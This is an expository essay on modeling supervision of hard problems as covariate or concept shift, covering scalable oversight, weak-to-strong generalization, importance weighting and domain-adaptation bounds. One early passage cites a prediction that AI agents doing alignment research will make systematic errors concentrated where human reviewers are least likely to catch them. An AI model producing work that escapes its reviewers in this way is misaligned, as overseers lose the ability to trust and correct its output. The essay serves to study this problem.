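# Covariate shift or concept shift: how to model supervision when problems get harder

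## Easy problems, hard problems and the two kinds of shift

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from problems paired with labels, which are answers supplied by a person or another model. The method works well when the labels are right, as they mostly are on easy problems, but even experts make mistakes on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people who hold or are studying for a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, even though those problems have objective answers. They therefore ask how anyone can train a model to solve hard problems when it is so difficult to label enough of them correctly.

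AI researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell whether it will run just by reading it. The worry now extends to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that when AI agents do this research, their output will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. It argues, in part, that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

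In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ansh Radhakrishnan distinguishes two responses. Developers can strengthen the supervisor (the person or weaker model whose labels train the system), for instance by having a second model criticise the answers under review. Or they can accept weak labels and try to get the student, the model that learns from them, to generalize correctly anyway. He thinks researchers should mix the two freely. The second response depends on how the labels the supervisor can provide relate statistically to the labels the developer wants.

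In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train a student only on easy problems and test it on hard ones. In weak-to-strong generalization, a student learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than that supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gave the second idea its name. The researchers trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels, and scored the larger model against the correct answers. They also ran easy-to-hard experiments with correct labels on the easy problems. In an appendix, they call one of these "a classic covariate shift problem" and describe their main experiment as focusing "more on concept shift and noisy labels". They leave open which of the two is closer to the real difficulty of supervising models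 on harder problems.

### What can change between training and test

Both terms come from the statistics of distribution shift, where the data at test time differ from the training data. Write x for a problem and y for its label. The joint distribution of problems and labels factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each problem appears. The factor p(y|x) is the labeling rule, which gives the probability of each label for a given problem. The rule can assign probability 1 to a single label or spread the probability over several, as it does when labelers disagree.

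Covariate shift means that p(x) changes between training and test while p(y|x) stays the same. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, illustrate it with a survey. A surveyor asks passers-by on a city's main square whether the city is overpopulated. Most of the people there live in the crowded centre, so "yes" comes up too often. Each resident would give the same answer anywhere, so the bias comes entirely from who was on the square. If the sample includes some people from the outskirts, the surveyor can correct the estimate by giving their answers more weight, which is called importance weighting.

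Concept shift means that p(y|x) differs between training and test. Kouw and Loog give the example of a medical prognosis with two classes, "remission" and "complications". In the test data, the labelers count more things as complications, so an identical patient can get a different label, and reweighting the patients can't fix that. They conclude that adaptation is impossible here without labeled data from the target, because estimating a conditional distribution requires observing x and y together.

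Researchers name these shifts inconsistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey, credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues with the first attempt to standardise the names, in 2012, and reports that new terms have accumulated since. "Label shift" is the term most likely to mislead a reader. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use it for a change in the labeling rule, while Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, use it for a change in how common each label is overall. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, use "posterior drift" for what Kouw and Loog call concept shift.

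| What differs | Kouw and Loog | Cai and Wei | Hupkes and colleagues | Somerstep and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of problems | covariate shift | covariate shift | covariate shift | covariate shift |
| The labeling rule | concept shift | posterior drift | label shift | posterior drift |
| Both at once | general domain shift | – | full shift | – |
| The overall share of each label | prior shift | – | – | label shift |

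Authors also disagree about whether concept shift requires p(x) to stay fixed. Kouw and Loog say it does. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) studies the case with p(x) fixed but acknowledges examples in which p(x) also changes, and *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) notes that the term sometimes covers any distribution shift. The middle usage suits the present problem best, so concept shift will mean any difference in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) also changes. Posterior drift will mean the strict case in which only p(y|x) differs.

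### Three sets of data

Much of the confusion about easy and hard problems goes away once the data sets have names. Let e(x) be the distribution of easy problems and h(x) that of hard ones. Let S(y|x) be the supervisor's labeling rule and T(y|x) the true one. Then there are three sets to keep apart:

- The easy set: easy problems with the supervisor's labels, distributed as e(x)S(y|x).
- The labeled hard set: hard problems with the supervisor's labels, distributed as h(x)S(y|x).
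- The answer key: hard problems with their true labels, distributed as h(x)T(y|x).

The developer wants a student that does well on the answer key, and in the situation that matters most nobody has one.

Suppose the student trains on the easy set. If the supervisor labels easy problems correctly, S and T agree on all of them, so the training data follows e(x)T(y|x). The answer key follows h(x)T(y|x). Only the distribution of problems differs, so this is covariate shift. Now suppose the student trains on the labeled hard set. The problems follow h(x) in both the training data and the answer key, but the labels follow S in training and T in the key. This is concept shift, specifically posterior drift. If a developer collects labels on both easy and hard problems, the training data differs from the answer key in both its problem distribution and its labeling.

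Somerstep and colleagues give a similar list of three entries for weak-to-strong generalization. The true labels on the target task correspond to the answer key, and the weak teacher's labels on that task correspond to the labeled hard set. The third entry is what the pretrained student produces before anyone trains it on the task, and it has nothing to do with easy problems. They also assume that p(x) is the same throughout, so their analysis falls under posterior drift.

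The supervisor's rule stays the same from the easy set to the labeled hard set, even though the labels go from good to bad. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, models the human judge as a single function H that takes any question and returns a probability distribution over answers. For a simple sum, H puts nearly all the probability on the right answer. For a subtle flaw in a long proof, it may put most of the probability on "no flaw". The supervisor therefore follows one rule on all problems, and that rule matches the truth on easy problems but not on hard ones.

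So going from the easy set to the labeled hard set is also covariate shift, with S as the rule that stays fixed. Calling the shift "covariate" therefore doesn't show which rule a student has learned. The easy set fits S and T equally well, so a student that has learned the truth and one that has learned the supervisor's judgment would give the same answers on it and differ only on hard problems.

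Theorists usually measure a change of rule as the average gap between the source's labeling function and the target's, taken over the problems of one domain or the other. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that this measure breaks down when some target problems never occur in the source, because the source's function is arbitrary on those problems. If easy and hard problems do not overlap at all, the easy data do not determine the source's rule on hard problems. The gap to the answer key is then zero if we fill in the true answers, and equals the supervisor's error on hard problems if we fill in what the supervisor would have said.

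The claim that the supervisor has one rule holds only if x is the whole problem. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. If x is only the phrase, the two kinds of review follow conflicting rules. Adding the product to x lets a single rule cover both, which turns the concept shift into a covariate shift. Similarly, if x is a summary that leaves out whatever makes a problem hard, S(y|x) will differ between an easy batch and a hard one. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this "supervision drift", meaning a change between contexts in how the inputs relate to the proxy labels, as opposed to a change in the underlying truth alone.

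The same trick could reconcile the supervisor's labels with the truth, but only in principle. Adding a note to each problem recording whether the supervisor or an infallible judge labeled it would give a single rule again. But to learn what the note means on hard problems, the student would need some hard examples labeled by the infallible judge, and those examples are missing.

### What "hard" can mean

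The discussion so far assumes that problems are already sorted into easy and hard. Hase and colleagues base the distinction on people's ability to label problems correctly and list several factors that might explain it: a problem may need specialised training, take longer, leave people unsure of their answer, divide people of similar expertise, or have a reliable method of solution that is too expensive to use. They then turn this into seven measures they can obtain. Six are human notions of difficulty, including school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is model-based and reflects how poorly models of a given type predict the answer after training on varying amounts of data.

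Burns and colleagues measured difficulty in other ways. Their chess puzzles came with Elo ratings, computed from how often human players solve each puzzle. For language tasks, they measured an item's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that reliably gets it right. They also repeatedly asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and computed ratings from its choices. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although those questions were sometimes easy for smaller models because they provided more context.

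These measures mix up difficulty for people, for the supervisor and for the student. Only difficulty for the supervisor opens a gap between S and T. A small model acting as supervisor may still correctly label a puzzle that baffles people. Difficulty for the student affects whether it could learn the answer even from perfect labels. Burns and colleagues warn that puzzles easy for humans can be hard for models and the reverse, and Hase and colleagues allow that human and model difficulty may correlate only weakly. So an experiment that moves from short questions to long ones, or from science for eight-year-olds to science for thirteen-year-olds, changes p(x), but the experimenter has to check whether the supervisor also goes from reliable to unreliable.

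Radhakrishnan suggests that problems people cannot evaluate need not be harder than those they can. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as alignment research, and people can judge the protocols better largely because more work has gone into that field. If he is right, part of the apparent jump from easy to hard problems is a jump between fields of similar difficulty, and developers could train on hard problems with trustworthy labels. He offers this as an intuition and concedes that it is far from guaranteed.

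### Random and systematic error

How much damage bad labels do depends on whether collecting more of them corrects the errors. Random errors average out when many independent labelers answer the same question. Most labelers share systematic errors, so adding more labels doesn't remove them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction, noting that a procedure can overcome noise in H by sampling enough but has to ask different questions where H is systematically wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors when they verify the work of models more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues use the term more loosely and count doing well on easy examples and badly on hard ones as a type of systematic error, even though some of those mistakes might average out with enough labelers.

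An invented example illustrates the difference. All questions have a yes or no answer, and labelers err independently given the question. On any easy question, each labeler is right with probability 98%. Of the hard questions, 80% are "noisy", and each labeler is right on any one of them with probability 80%. The other 20% are "traps", which mislead people, and each labeler is right on any one of them with probability only 30%. A single label on a random hard question is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

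Across the hard questions as a whole, however, labelers' mistakes are correlated, because most people get the trap questions wrong. Two labelers are both wrong on a random hard question with probability 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.13. If their mistakes were independent across questions, the probability would be 0.3² = 0.09.

Suppose a developer now collects several labels per question and keeps the majority answer. The table gives the probability that this answer is right.

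| Labelers per question | Noisy questions | Traps | All hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 80.6% |
| Without limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Voting cures the noisy questions and makes the traps worse. The overall figure settles at 80%, the share of hard questions that are not traps. (It is slightly higher with 11 labelers because the noisy questions approach their limit faster than the traps do.)

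Suppose the true answer to a question is yes, so that T(yes|x) = 1. The supervisor's rule gives S(yes|x) = 0.98 if the question is easy, 0.8 if it is noisy and 0.3 if it is a trap. S therefore differs from T on all three kinds of question, and even the easy set involves a little concept shift. The more probable label under S is still the true one on easy and noisy questions, and it flips only on traps. Cai and Wei assume that such flips don't occur in their theory of posterior drift, which describes how far labels from one rule can help in learning another. They think it reasonable to suppose that a crowd worker's answer is correct with probability at least one half, but on traps the supervisor's answer is correct with probability only 0.3.

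## The case for a fixed labeling rule

A developer who knows that the supervisor's answers to trap questions are unreliable can leave those questions out and train the student only on easy problems. The argument is that whether a proof has a gap, or a program crashes on a given input, doesn't depend on who checks it. On this covariate-shift view, hard problems are new inputs to the same task.

Engineers often deal with milder versions of this. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then adapted to a new user. Each user receives different mail, but users generally agree on what is spam, so the old labels remain useful. Cai and Wei mention a disease classifier trained on patients in clinical studies and then applied to the general public.

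A fixed rule would also be convenient in practice, because the standard correction for covariate shift would then need only unanswered problems from the hard distribution. A developer can collect thousands of these without solving any.

### Weighting easy problems to stand in for hard ones

Let L(f(x), y) be the loss, the penalty when a student f answers f(x) and the label is y. The developer wants the average loss on the answer key to be small. Summing over all problems and labels, that average is

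Σ L(f(x), y) h(x) T(y|x)

Multiplying and dividing by the distribution of the easy data gives

Σ L(f(x), y) [h(x) T(y|x) / (e(x) T(y|x))] e(x) T(y|x)

T appears above and below the line in the bracket, so it cancels:

Σ L(f(x), y) [h(x) / e(x)] e(x) T(y|x)

The result, which Kouw and Loog derive this way, is an average over the easy data, with each example multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = h(x)/e(x). The identity holds only if e(x) is above zero wherever h(x) is, a condition that Liu and Ziebart state explicitly in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017). The method goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). According to *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022), Shimodaira also proved that the weighted estimator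 is consistent, meaning it converges to its target as the data grow without limit.

The cancellation works for any fixed rule, including a bad one. If the labels come from S, the same algebra gives the average loss on the hard set as labeled by S, and the student that minimises this loss is the one that best predicts the supervisor's labels. The case for a fixed labeling rule therefore depends on S and T agreeing wherever the training data lie.

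An invented example shows a drawback of the weights. The task is to count the unit squares in a square of side 1 (the easy band), 2 (medium) or 3 (hard). The training data are mostly easy and the test data are mostly hard.

| Band | Training share | Test share | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (side 1) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Medium (side 2) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
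| Hard (side 3) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |

With 1,000 labels, the 100 hard ones carry 60% of the weight, so the weighted average is much noisier than an ordinary average of 1,000 examples. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 3,917, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/3,917, or about 255. As a rule of thumb, the developer's 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 255 equally weighted ones.

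The effective sample size falls steeply as hard examples become rarer. If the training shares were 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with the same test distribution, each hard example would have a weight of 60, and the ten hard examples would carry 60% of the total weight. The effective sample size would be about 27.

With continuous inputs, the weights can have infinite variance even when the two distributions look similar. In Kouw and Loog's example, the training and test inputs follow bell curves with the same centre, and the training inputs have variance 1. The variance of the weights is infinite once the variance of the test inputs passes 2. In practice, one example then tends to get a huge weight and the rest almost none, so the student effectively learns from that one example. Liu and Ziebart note that the finite-sample guarantees for importance weighting require the average squared weight to be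 finite, and that real data often violate this requirement.

Developers also have to estimate the weights, since they rarely know e(x) or h(x). Kouw and Loog describe methods that estimate the ratio directly. These methods choose non-negative weights, averaging about 1, so that the weighted easy problems match a sample of unlabeled hard ones as closely as possible.

### When the weights are unnecessary

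Suppose the student in the example can only learn rules of the form y = ax, where x is the side of the square. The correct rule is y = x², so no value of a is right for every side, and statisticians call such a model misspecified. Ordinary least squares on the training data gives a = 2.11, and the student answers 6.3 for a square of side 3, when the correct answer is 9. With importance weights, a rises to 2.79 and the answer to 8.4. The mean squared error on the test falls from 4.4 to 1.3. The student becomes less accurate on the easy band, where its answer for a square of side 1 rises from 2.1 to 2.8, when the correct answer is 1.

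A student that learns rules of the form y = ax² gets a = 1 with or without weights. Tian (2024) gives a short general argument in a set of slides titled *Lecture 3* and credits Shimodaira with the first analysis. Suppose the student trains by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that give the observed labels the highest probability. On any single problem, the expected log-probability of the label is highest when the student's distribution over labels equals the true one. If some parameter setting reproduces T exactly, that setting is best on each problem separately, and hence on any mixture of problems. Importance weights change only the mixture, so they can't change which setting is best. If no setting reproduces T, fitting some problems better means fitting others worse, and the best setting depends on the mixture.

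Large neural networks can represent a very wide range of rules, so they may come close to being correctly specified. A developer could then train them on easy problems without the weights, which reduce the effective amount of data. But Tian's argument shows only that the true setting is among those that fit the easy data best, and the networks' flexibility makes it harder to determine the rule from that data. If all the training squares have side 1, for example, y = x and y = x² fit every label perfectly, and a student that can represent both could learn either.

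### A bound on the error for hard problems

How badly can a student do on hard problems if it trained on easy ones without weights? The best-known answer is a theorem in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' paper. For questions with two possible answers, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it gives

err_hard(f) ≤ err_easy(f) + ½ d(e, h) + λ

The first term on the right is the student's error rate on easy problems, which the developer can measure.

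The second, the divergence, measures how different the easy and hard problems are for this kind of student. Any two models that the student could become disagree at some rate on easy problems and at some rate on hard ones. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all such pairs of models. A developer can estimate it without labels by training a suitable classifier to tell easy problems from hard ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. The omitted sampling term covers the error in this estimate and shrinks as the developer collects more unlabeled problems.

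The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of error on easy problems and error on hard problems that any single model achieves. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues call the model that achieves it the ideal joint hypothesis. Computing λ requires correct labels for hard problems.

The proof compares the student with the ideal joint hypothesis, f*. The student's error on hard problems is at most the error of f* there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement on easy problems. Their disagreement rate on easy problems is at most the sum of their errors there, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The student's error on hard problems is therefore at most its error on easy problems plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of f*'s errors on easy and hard problems.

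Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues do not assume a shared labeling rule, and they include any conflict between the rules in λ. λ is zero if the rule is shared, the easy labels are correct, and the student can represent T, because T itself makes no errors on either set. So the covariate-shift view has the advantage of removing the one term that the developer can't estimate.

The remaining bound may still be too large to be useful. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, with the same three bands and shares as before. Two possible students that give opposite answers on the hard band and the same answers elsewhere disagree on 10% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions, so half the divergence is 0.5. Even if the student makes no mistakes on the training questions, the bound then allows a test error of 50%, the same as random guessing. More training labels don't lower this bound.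 The weighted student loses three quarters of its effective data, but it closes the gap as labels accumulate.

Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say in *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* that bounds of this type are hard to verify in practice and often vacuous. They find that even without any shift, a classical bound for a small image classifier trained on 50,000 examples allows its test error to exceed its training error by up to 1.185, although no error rate can exceed 1.

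They also describe a popular way to shrink the divergence, by passing the problems through a neural network that makes the easy and hard ones look alike. They argue that the gap then vanishes under covariate shift. But that requires the labeling rule to stay fixed given the network's features, which doesn't follow from its being fixed given the whole problem. A network could make hard problems look like easy ones by discarding the information that makes their answers different. λ would then rise as the divergence fell, but the developer would see only the change in divergence.

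### A shared rule and similar inputs are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learner can do without a small λ, even with plenty of unlabeled hard problems to study. In the paper's main example, the problems are evenly spaced points on a line. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the test contains only the even-numbered points, all with the correct label 1. The possible students are thresholds, which answer 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right.

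No point has two labels, so a single labeling rule covers both sets and this is covariate shift. The training and test points interleave, so shrinking the spacing makes the divergence between them arbitrarily small. One threshold fits the training data perfectly and another fits the test data perfectly, but no single threshold does well on both. A student that has learned from the training data to answer 0 everywhere gets almost every test point wrong.

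The general proof uses two possible labeling rules. Both give the label 0 to every odd-numbered point, but one gives 1 to every even-numbered point and the other gives 0. The training labels and the unlabeled test points are the same in both cases, so the learner must behave the same way in both. Its error rates under the two rules add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. The theorem holds for any learning method and any amount of data. A companion theorem shows that a shared rule and a small λ are also not enough if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small λ are enough even without a shared rule. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting.

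These are worst-case results, and a defender of the covariate-shift view can fairly reply that real answers don't flip at every other point. The theorems rule out a guarantee, but learning can still succeed in many cases. They also show that "the truth doesn't change" is a much weaker premise than it sounds. Some problems that are hard for people resemble routine exercises but have the opposite answer, and the odd and even points are a reasonable, if exaggerated, model of those problems.

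Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also give two examples about importance weighting that bear directly on supervision. In one, the training problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test problems between 0.9 and 1. The training label is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The threshold that best fits the training data as a whole is 0.7, so the student answers 0 for the top tenth. If the training labels are correct, the student gets every test problem wrong without weighting, and its test error falls to zero when weighting makes only the top tenth count.

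Now suppose that the correct labels in the top tenth are 0, so the training labels there are wrong. The weighted student learns the wrong labels and fails on every test problem, while the unweighted student, which did not fit those labels, gets every problem right. The training labels and the unlabeled test problems are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case applies. If the top tenth consists of the problems that the supervisor finds hardest, weighting towards them helps the student when the supervisor is reliable but makes it fail when the supervisor is unreliable.

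### What faster guarantees require

Later theorists have looked for conditions that exclude the odd and even points without assuming the conclusion. Some such condition is necessary. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that, even when the training and test data share the same labeling function, guarantees are impossible without strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples.

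Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, assume that the probability of a "yes" label is smooth, changing between neighbouring problems by at most a constant times a power of the distance between them. They also assume a limit on how many test problems have a probability close to one half, where a small estimation error can flip the answer. Under these conditions they prove upper and lower limits on how fast any learner can improve with more labels.

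How much easy labels help then depends on a number γ, the transfer exponent. Write B(x, r) for the set of problems within distance r of a problem x, e(B) and h(B) for the shares of easy and hard problems in that set, and Δ for the largest distance between any two problems. The exponent is the smallest γ for which some positive constant C satisfies

e(B(x, r)) ≥ C h(B(x, r)) (r/Δ)^γ

for every distance r and essentially every hard problem x. The condition ensures that each hard problem has easy neighbours, and γ describes how quickly they thin out as one looks closer. If the importance weights never exceed some fixed number, as in the three-band example where the largest is 6, γ is zero. Correct labels on hard problems then speed up learning only once they greatly outnumber the easy labels. As γ grows, easy labels become less useful and each hard one more valuable.

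The lower limits hold even for a learner that has e(x) and h(x) exactly. Unlabeled hard problems are cheap, which made the view attractive, but they can't improve on these rates. Kpotufe and Martinet do extend an existing procedure so that it collects labels for hard problems only when they would help, even if γ isn't known in advance. A developer with a small budget for expert labels would want a procedure like this.

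*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* uses the average squared weight, which is about 3.9 in the three-band example. It assumes that the rule belongs to a family of functions whose smoothness is determined by a chosen similarity measure. A rare pocket of hard problems with hardly any easy neighbours can make γ infinite while the average stays finite, because the condition defining γ has to hold around nearly all hard problems.

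Whether problems in mathematics or programming satisfy such conditions depends on which problems count as neighbours. Changing one character can break a working program, so the labeling rule isn't smooth in the text. It would have to be smooth in the student's internal representation of the program. These theorems assume a distance is given and don't show how to find a good one.

These guarantees all fail when hard problems have no easy counterparts. Computing the importance weight would then require dividing by zero, and Kpotufe and Martinet show that γ is infinite and easy labels have almost no effect on the achievable rate. A student limited to rules of the form y = ax² can still learn the correct answer for side 3 from one label for side 1. That one label is enough only because the rules are restricted to that form, so any guarantee has to come from an assumption about the rule, such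 as that the features of hard problems are combinations of features found in easy ones. Whether pretrained language models have a helpful restriction built in is an empirical question, which Hase and colleagues approached by training them on easy data.

### When 2% of the easy labels are wrong

The view's other premise is that the easy labels are correct. Suppose instead that errors are random and each label has an independent 2% chance of being flipped. A student whose true error rate is r will then disagree with a proportion 0.02 + 0.96r of the labels. The student with the lowest r still has the lowest disagreement, so enough data will identify it.

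With limited data, random errors can still hurt a student that relies heavily on a few examples. Liu and Ziebart trained classifiers on artificial data with 5% noise and varied how far they assumed the training data would generalize. Test predictions improved as they moved away from the most cautious assumption, but got worse again at the least cautious one, which is equivalent to full importance weighting. They attribute the decline to the noise.

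Systematic errors are much worse. Suppose a supervisor checking proofs always accepts an invalid one if the word "clearly" hides the gap, and such proofs make up 2% of the easy set and 40% of the hard problems. A student that has learned the supervisor's rule, S, matches every easy label, while a student that has learned the true rule, T, contradicts 2% of them. With 10,000 easy labels, S matches 200 more than T does, and collecting more labels of the same kind only strengthens the evidence for S. But the student that learned S is wrong on 40% of the hard problems.

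The Ben-David bound on the student's error on hard problems is the sum of three terms. The first is the student's error against the easy labels, which is 0. The second is half the divergence, which is at least 0.38 because S and T disagree on 2% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones. The third is λ, which is at most 0.02 because T contradicts 2% of the easy labels and makes no errors on the hard problems. If no other pair of models has a larger gap between its disagreement rates on easy and hard problems, the terms add up to 0.40, which is exactly the student's error on the hard problems.

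Almost all of that comes from the divergence. A related bound in Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, has separate terms for "posterior drift" and "covariate shift", and the same example contributes 0.04 to the first and at least 0.76 to the second. A developer who looked only at the labels would find them 98% accurate and blame unfamiliar problems, even though a student with correct labels would have had no reason to learn S. Importance weighting would make the student worse, because the mislabeled proofs are 20 times as common in the hard set as in the easy one and would get a weight of 20.

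So the premise has to be that the supervisor is nearly always right on easy problems, and that its mistakes there are either random or follow patterns that are no more common among hard problems. Checking this takes more work than measuring accuracy. To be 95% confident of catching at least one instance of a pattern that affects 2% of easy labels, a developer has to audit about 150 of them. A pattern that affects only 0.1% of easy labels but is 20 times as common among hard problems could cause errors on 2% of the hard ones, and catching it with the same confidence takes about 3,000 audits. The audits also need an independent check, such as running the program or verifying the proof formally, because more labelers of the same kind would accept the same bad proofs. Such checks are often feasible on easy problems, which may be the best practical reason for training on them.

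## The case for a changed labeling rule

Training only on easy problems keeps the supervisor's worst mistakes out of the data, but it also excludes the hard problems, which many developers will want to include. Easy labels reveal almost nothing about hard problems that have no easy counterparts, and people who rate a model's answers to real requests will inevitably rate some that they can't check. Once supervisors label hard problems, the training data follow h(x)S(y|x) and reflect the supervisors' judgment. On the concept-shift view, this is the central fact about supervising hard problems, and theorems that assume a shared labeling rule don't apply to it.

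The algebra behind importance weighting shows what goes wrong. Rewriting the student's average loss on the answer key as an average over the labeled hard set gives

Σ L(f(x), y) h(x) T(y|x) = Σ L(f(x), y) [T(y|x) / S(y|x)] h(x) S(y|x)

Under covariate shift, the importance weights are ratios of problem frequencies, which a developer can estimate from unlabeled problems. When only the labeling rule changes, those frequencies cancel and the weights are ratios of labeling rules. For a trap question whose true answer is yes, a "yes" label gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and a "no" label gets a weight of 0. The developer would need the true answers to compute these weights. The Ben-David bound doesn't help, because it puts the conflict between the rules into λ, which nobody can estimate without the true answers.

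More labels from the same supervisors don't show whether the majority is right. If 70% of labelers answer no to a question, they may be fairly reliable and correct, or the question may be a trap whose answer is yes. In the invented example, labels split 70–30 on traps and 80–20 on noisy questions, so a developer could tell the two kinds of hard question apart, but only if they already knew those accuracies.

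The concept-shift view therefore needs its own assumption about how S relates to T. The assumptions statisticians have proposed differ mainly in how they treat the decision boundary, which separates problems where "yes" is the more likely label from those where "no" is.

### Drift that leaves the boundary in place

Cai and Wei write P for the source distribution and Q for the target distribution, which here are the labeled hard set and the answer key. Each has a regression function, the probability of a "yes" label given the problem:

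η_P(x) = S(yes|x) and η_Q(x) = T(yes|x)

In the simplest version of their model, η_P(x) = φ(η_Q(x)), where the link φ is a strictly increasing function with φ(½) = ½. The likelier a "yes" is under the true rule, the likelier the supervisor is to give one, and a toss-up under one rule is a toss-up under the other. The formal version drops the link and keeps two inequalities, which must hold for every problem:

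(η_P(x) − ½)(η_Q(x) − ½) ≥ 0

|η_P(x) − ½| ≥ C |η_Q(x) − ½|^γ

Under the first condition, the two probabilities never fall on opposite sides of one half, so the supervisor and the truth have the same decision boundary. The second condition sets a minimum on how strongly the supervisor's labels favor the right answer. C is a positive constant, and γ is the relative signal exponent, which is unrelated to Kpotufe and Martinet's transfer exponent, also written γ.

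With C = 1 and γ = 2, the supervisor's probability of "yes" must be at least 0.66 when the true probability is 0.9, but it can be as low as 0.51 when the true probability is 0.6. Detecting a difference of 0.01 from 0.5 takes roughly 100 times as many labels as detecting a difference of 0.1, so a large γ greatly increases the number of labels needed to learn close calls.

Cai and Wei treat differences in labeling accuracy as posterior drift. Their first example is crowdsourcing, where a developer has many labels from the public and a few better ones from experts. They expect the two groups to find the same questions easy, so they tie the strength of one group's signal to the strength of the other's.

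### How many drifted labels replace a clean one

Their main result is a minimax rate, meaning the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee, up to constant factors. The error in question is the excess error, or how much more often a student is wrong than the best possible classifier. With n_P labels from the source and n_Q from the target, the rate is

(n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_Q)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

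Here d is the number of features that describe a problem. The smoothness β, between 0 and 1, limits how abruptly η_Q can change between neighbouring problems, and a larger α means that fewer problems have two almost equally likely labels. The first term in the outer bracket is the effective sample size of the source data, which is the number of clean labels that would be as informative as the n_P drifted ones.

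With β = 1 and d = 2, and ignoring constant factors, a million drifted labels are worth the following:

| γ | Exponent on n_P | Equivalent clean labels | Drifted labels per clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4/3 | 100,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The number of drifted labels needed to match one clean label also grows as drifted labels accumulate. With γ = 2, a thousand drifted labels are as useful as a hundred clean ones, a ratio of ten to one.

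Drifted labels can be worth more than clean ones, as in the first row. If 60% of patients with a certain record relapse, doctors asked to predict the outcome may nearly all say "relapse". It then takes fewer predictions than actual outcomes to identify the more likely outcome. Cai and Wei ran their simulations in this favourable region, with γ = 0.3, so they are weak evidence about supervisors whose labels are more evenly split than the true outcomes.

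Their test on real data is closer to ordinary supervision. The task was to tell farms from forests using satellite measurements, with 50 expert labels and 25 to 800 labels from the public mapping project OpenStreetMap. They used a version of their method that estimates the unknown exponents from the data. On 166 other expert-labeled cases, this version beat a method that pooled the two kinds of label, especially with 100 to 400 public labels.

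The rate remains meaningful when n_Q is zero, so a student can approach the best possible classifier on the answer key without seeing any true labels. It can do so because the shared boundary guarantees that the supervisor's more probable answer is right. Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation to concept shift is impossible without labeled target data, but here that guarantee supplies the information those labels would have provided.

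The excess error can shrink faster when the supervisor's judgments are smooth. *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020) extends Cai and Wei's theory, which restricted only the target's smoothness, by giving the source its own smoothness, β_P. With γ = 2, d = 2, α = 1 and a fairly jagged true rule (β = 0.25), the excess error shrinks in proportion to n_P^(−1/6) without the benefit of source smoothness, and to n_P^(−1/4) when β_P = 1. Getting the error down to about a tenth then takes on the order of 10,000 supervisor labels instead of a million.

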